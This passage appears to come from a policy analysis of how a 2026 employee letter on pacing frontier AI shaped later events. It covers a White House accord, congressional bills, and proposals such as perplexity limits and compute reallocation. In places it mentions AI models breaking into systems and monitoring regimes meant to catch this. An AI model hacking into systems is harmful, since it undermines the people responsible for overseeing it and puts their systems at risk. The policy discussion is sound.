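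The evidence from the European Parliament is somewhat better. In April 2023, a dozen members working on the EU's AI Act published a letter in response to the pause letter. They disagreed with some of its more alarmist statements but shared some of its concerns, and they asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen to convene a world summit on AI. They named the pause letter as something they were answering, so it clearly had some influence on what they did that month. It is much harder to show that it changed the AI Act, which the EU had proposed two years earlier.

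The pause letter has also remained a point of reference. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* mentioned it in late 2026 when introducing a new plan for a ten-year pause. The same article noted that the US and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. The letter therefore probably influenced the debate more than policy, and nothing suggests that it changed how the leading labs trained their models.

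### Trump's rejection of a slowdown

*Pacing the Frontier* was addressed to the US government, so the president's view mattered more to its signers than it had to those who signed in 2023. In September, Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social that there was "a sick conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centres" and that only China was happy about it. Asianet Newsable traces the argument to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown that month, so Trump was probably reacting more to Amodei and the executives who backed him than to the employees' letter. His adviser David Sacks told CBS News that labs that couldn't make their products safe should "step aside" for others.

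The letter's signers asked only for tools, so someone could support their request and still want to win a race against China. Trump did not make this distinction in his post, and he does not seem to have ordered any work on the international effort the signers wanted.

Many people share his view about China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American labs so closely. They learn from American models through distillation and copy methods that American labs have already proved. If this is worth six months to them, and American labs held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lack about six months' worth of models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

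Limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead over China, but ChinaTalk thinks they probably wouldn't eliminate it. The estimate depends on how much Chinese labs rely on American work, and Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 is a distilled copy. Still, Trump's objection is much weaker against a moderate slowdown than against a long halt.

In an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). A majority of every political party, age group and gender chose "too fast". The poll does not show that the letters persuaded anyone, because it followed a summer of AI break-ins, and many people who want slower progress are worried about jobs or electricity use, which the July letter did not mention.

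### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the executives were the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

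The accord has four layers. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack into systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it too. Finally, a committee of independent board members should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

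| Subject | *Pacing the Frontier*, July | White House accord, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | The US government, in support of an international effort | Companies that train and deploy frontier models |
| Main danger | AI development that accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control it | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack |
| Request or promise | Technical and governance tools for setting the pace | Controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee |
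| Speed of development | The main subject | Not covered by the four layers |
| Competition between labs | Pressure on every company not to slow down alone | Regular meetings to set standards and best practices |
| Other countries | Part of the effort | No foreign company or government signed |
| Enforcement | Left open | No penalties; laws possible later |

The documents overlap in two places. Outside auditors could help verify a slowdown, and the companies could use their regular meetings to agree on one. But the auditor's job under the accord is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*), so a lab could pass every year while doubling its pace of AI development. NDTV Profit adds that the accord does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they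 apply, so a company might be able to pick a lenient auditor.

Anthropic and OpenAI had promised more than the accord did two weeks earlier, when they offered outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The accord was a bigger step for Meta. Zuckerberg had complained in July about rivals' talk of doom, but he now called the commitments of every major American lab "a significant positive step".

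The signers disagreed about what they had signed. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about the risks. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work.

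The accord probably owes little to the July letter. Infosecurity Magazine connects the accord's language about hacking to the break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, and nothing in the four layers matches the letter as closely. The letter may have helped by showing the White House that senior researchers were worried. But its signers had asked for help with a problem that companies cannot solve separately, and the accord makes each company responsible for its own technology.

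### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan sponsors another of the three, the FRONTIER Act.

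The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the closest to *Pacing the Frontier* because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but it isn't clear that the letter influenced it. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which resembles Amodei's September proposal more than anything in the letter. A sponsor could have arrived at both ideas from news of the summer's break-ins.

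Other politicians drew on the letter more openly. Senator Bernie Sanders cited its signers when he demanded that three chief executives pause development, though he did so in his own letter, not a bill. The five state lawmakers who wrote to the labs in September asked for a "pacing" framework, using the word that the employees' letter had made common. In 2024, a California committee considering a bill quoted "Right to Warn" at length, but the governor vetoed the bill.

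The SAFE AI Act's timing is also a problem, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start and so could not apply before the middle of 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could bring a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

### Tools for pacing since July

The letter's clearest influence has been on research into how to slow AI down. A week after it appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals they had spent "the better part of a week" working out in response. They quoted the letter's request but partly departed from it, suggesting that the United States might do well to start with its own companies and seek an international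 agreement afterwards. They described the ideas as tentative.

The group had published a plan for international pacing before the letter came out, so it would probably have worked on the subject even without the letter. But it might not have produced domestic proposals that week.

More than three months later, the policy writer Anton Leicht described a fragile consensus in Washington and San Francisco that somebody should perhaps pace the frontier, but complained that "no one knows what that means" (Leicht, 2026, *Putting Pacing Into Practice*). His complaint is partly about the vagueness that made the letter so easy to sign. He thinks policymakers will try to pace the frontier fairly soon, and will choose a flawed method if nobody has prepared a good one.

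In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) offered one of the more specific methods. Each lab would regularly disclose how it divides its computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The lab would then have to move computing power from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. In the paper's example, a lab that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research cuts this to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

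In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed a much stronger limit than the July signers had requested. Two of them explained to Nautilus that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. This pause might last ten years. It would be easier to enforce than a promise because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips.

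#### METR's measurement of Anthropic

Setting the speed of AI development requires measuring it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's recent progress to be roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR based this estimate on benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with staff. It thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

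The range is wide, from Anthropic having sped up by about a third to it doing three years' work in one. A regulator could hardly enforce a speed limit with a measure this imprecise, but could still tell that the company had not slowed down.

Anthropic redacted much of the report, including METR's analysis of what might hold progress back. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is fair, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking some of the findings that most affected METR's view of the risk. McCandlish also said the project began earlier in the year and was separate from Anthropic's later promise to embed evaluators, so it is poor evidence of the letter's influence.

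#### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 22 November Pachocki published figures that labs usually keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that was not in their training data, and reported the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At around 0.76, OpenAI's models began consistently solving long-standing mathematical problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

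These differences look small. If OpenAI used the natural logarithm, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next piece of code was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for the model at 0.76. Pachocki admits that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which.

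In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A lab would take nearly three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. Pachocki attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

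He suggested that labs agree on a first limit and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. This provides a trigger and a condition for lifting the limit, two things that *Pacing the Frontier* left open. It also improves on the threshold that the Future of Life Institute suggested in 2023, which was the amount of computation used in a training run, because labs have since learned to get much more out of the same computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who made that point but was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

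*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) identifies several ways the limit could fail. For example, a lab could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model might be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to every Z in the test. Auditors would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

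A lab could also obey the limit honestly while discovering better training methods. If it later broke the agreement, or the limit was lifted, it could use them all at once and catch up very quickly. The limit may also come too late, if current base models are already good enough for later stages of training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because a flawed standard gives the labs something to improve, but only if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and Pachocki did not name one.

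Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He warned that the score has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code, so a lab could keep improving its models at that stage without raising its score.

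This exchange is the best evidence that relations among the labs have changed. Within two weeks, two competitors published data they would normally hide from each other. Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, were the second and third names on *Pacing the Frontier*. But when Pachocki explained why he was publishing, he linked to Amodei's September essay, not the letter.

### The ban on Chinese open models

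The companies that signed the open-weights letter in July had more success, at least on the surface. The US government does not seem to have adopted the ban on Chinese open-weight models that many of them feared. The White House framework that Axios described in early August, less than two weeks after the letter, did not restrict released open models.

The letter may have contributed, since it showed officials that most of the American technology industry opposed restrictions. But officials had already blocked four similar measures in 2025 without a letter. Amodei, the most prominent executive who refused to sign, opposed a ban too, so the administration had little reason to go ahead with one. The signers also had an easier task than the employees did, because they wanted the government not to act.

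The administration put pressure on Chinese labs in another way. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule is much closer to the chip controls in Amodei's reply than to anything in the letter he declined to sign. This doesn't show that Amodei caused the rule, because the United States had already restricted chip sales to China for years.

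### Shared knowledge or cheap credit

The best argument that letters matter rests on the "common knowledge" that John Schulman hoped *Pacing the Frontier* would create. Once researchers at rival labs have seen each other's names on the list, any of them can propose a joint limit with less risk, because they can expect a serious answer. thezvi was encouraged for a similar reason, and thought the level of support was itself important evidence. Schulman also hoped that labs would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved, which is roughly what Pachocki and Kaplan have begun to do.

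On the sceptical view, letters let companies look responsible without giving anything up. *Pacing the Frontier* is so mild that almost nothing a lab does could contradict it. Anthropic endorsed the letter and worked at about twice its earlier speed without contradicting it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes Pachocki making that argument soon after his own company had shipped GPT-6 Astra. The White House accord fits this view even better, because the companies got a ceremony with the president in return for promises that nobody can enforce.

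The sceptics are probably right about the endorsements and the accord, but their explanation fits the release of data less well. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of OpenAI, thanked the company for releasing its figures "at a real cost to itself", and a lab that only wanted to look good could have found an easier way. The labs also gave something up by briefly delaying training. This doesn't prove that the letter caused the change, since the break-ins gave the same people strong reasons to act.

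Labs have still not accepted a limit that would stop them from doing something they want to do. Axios reported in July that AI leaders increasingly agreed a slowdown might be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone, and this was still largely true in December. Pachocki has asked for an industry standard that would set the first limit. If the labs agree on a numerical limit and one of them later stops on reaching it, it will be much easier to believe that the shared knowledge was worth having.
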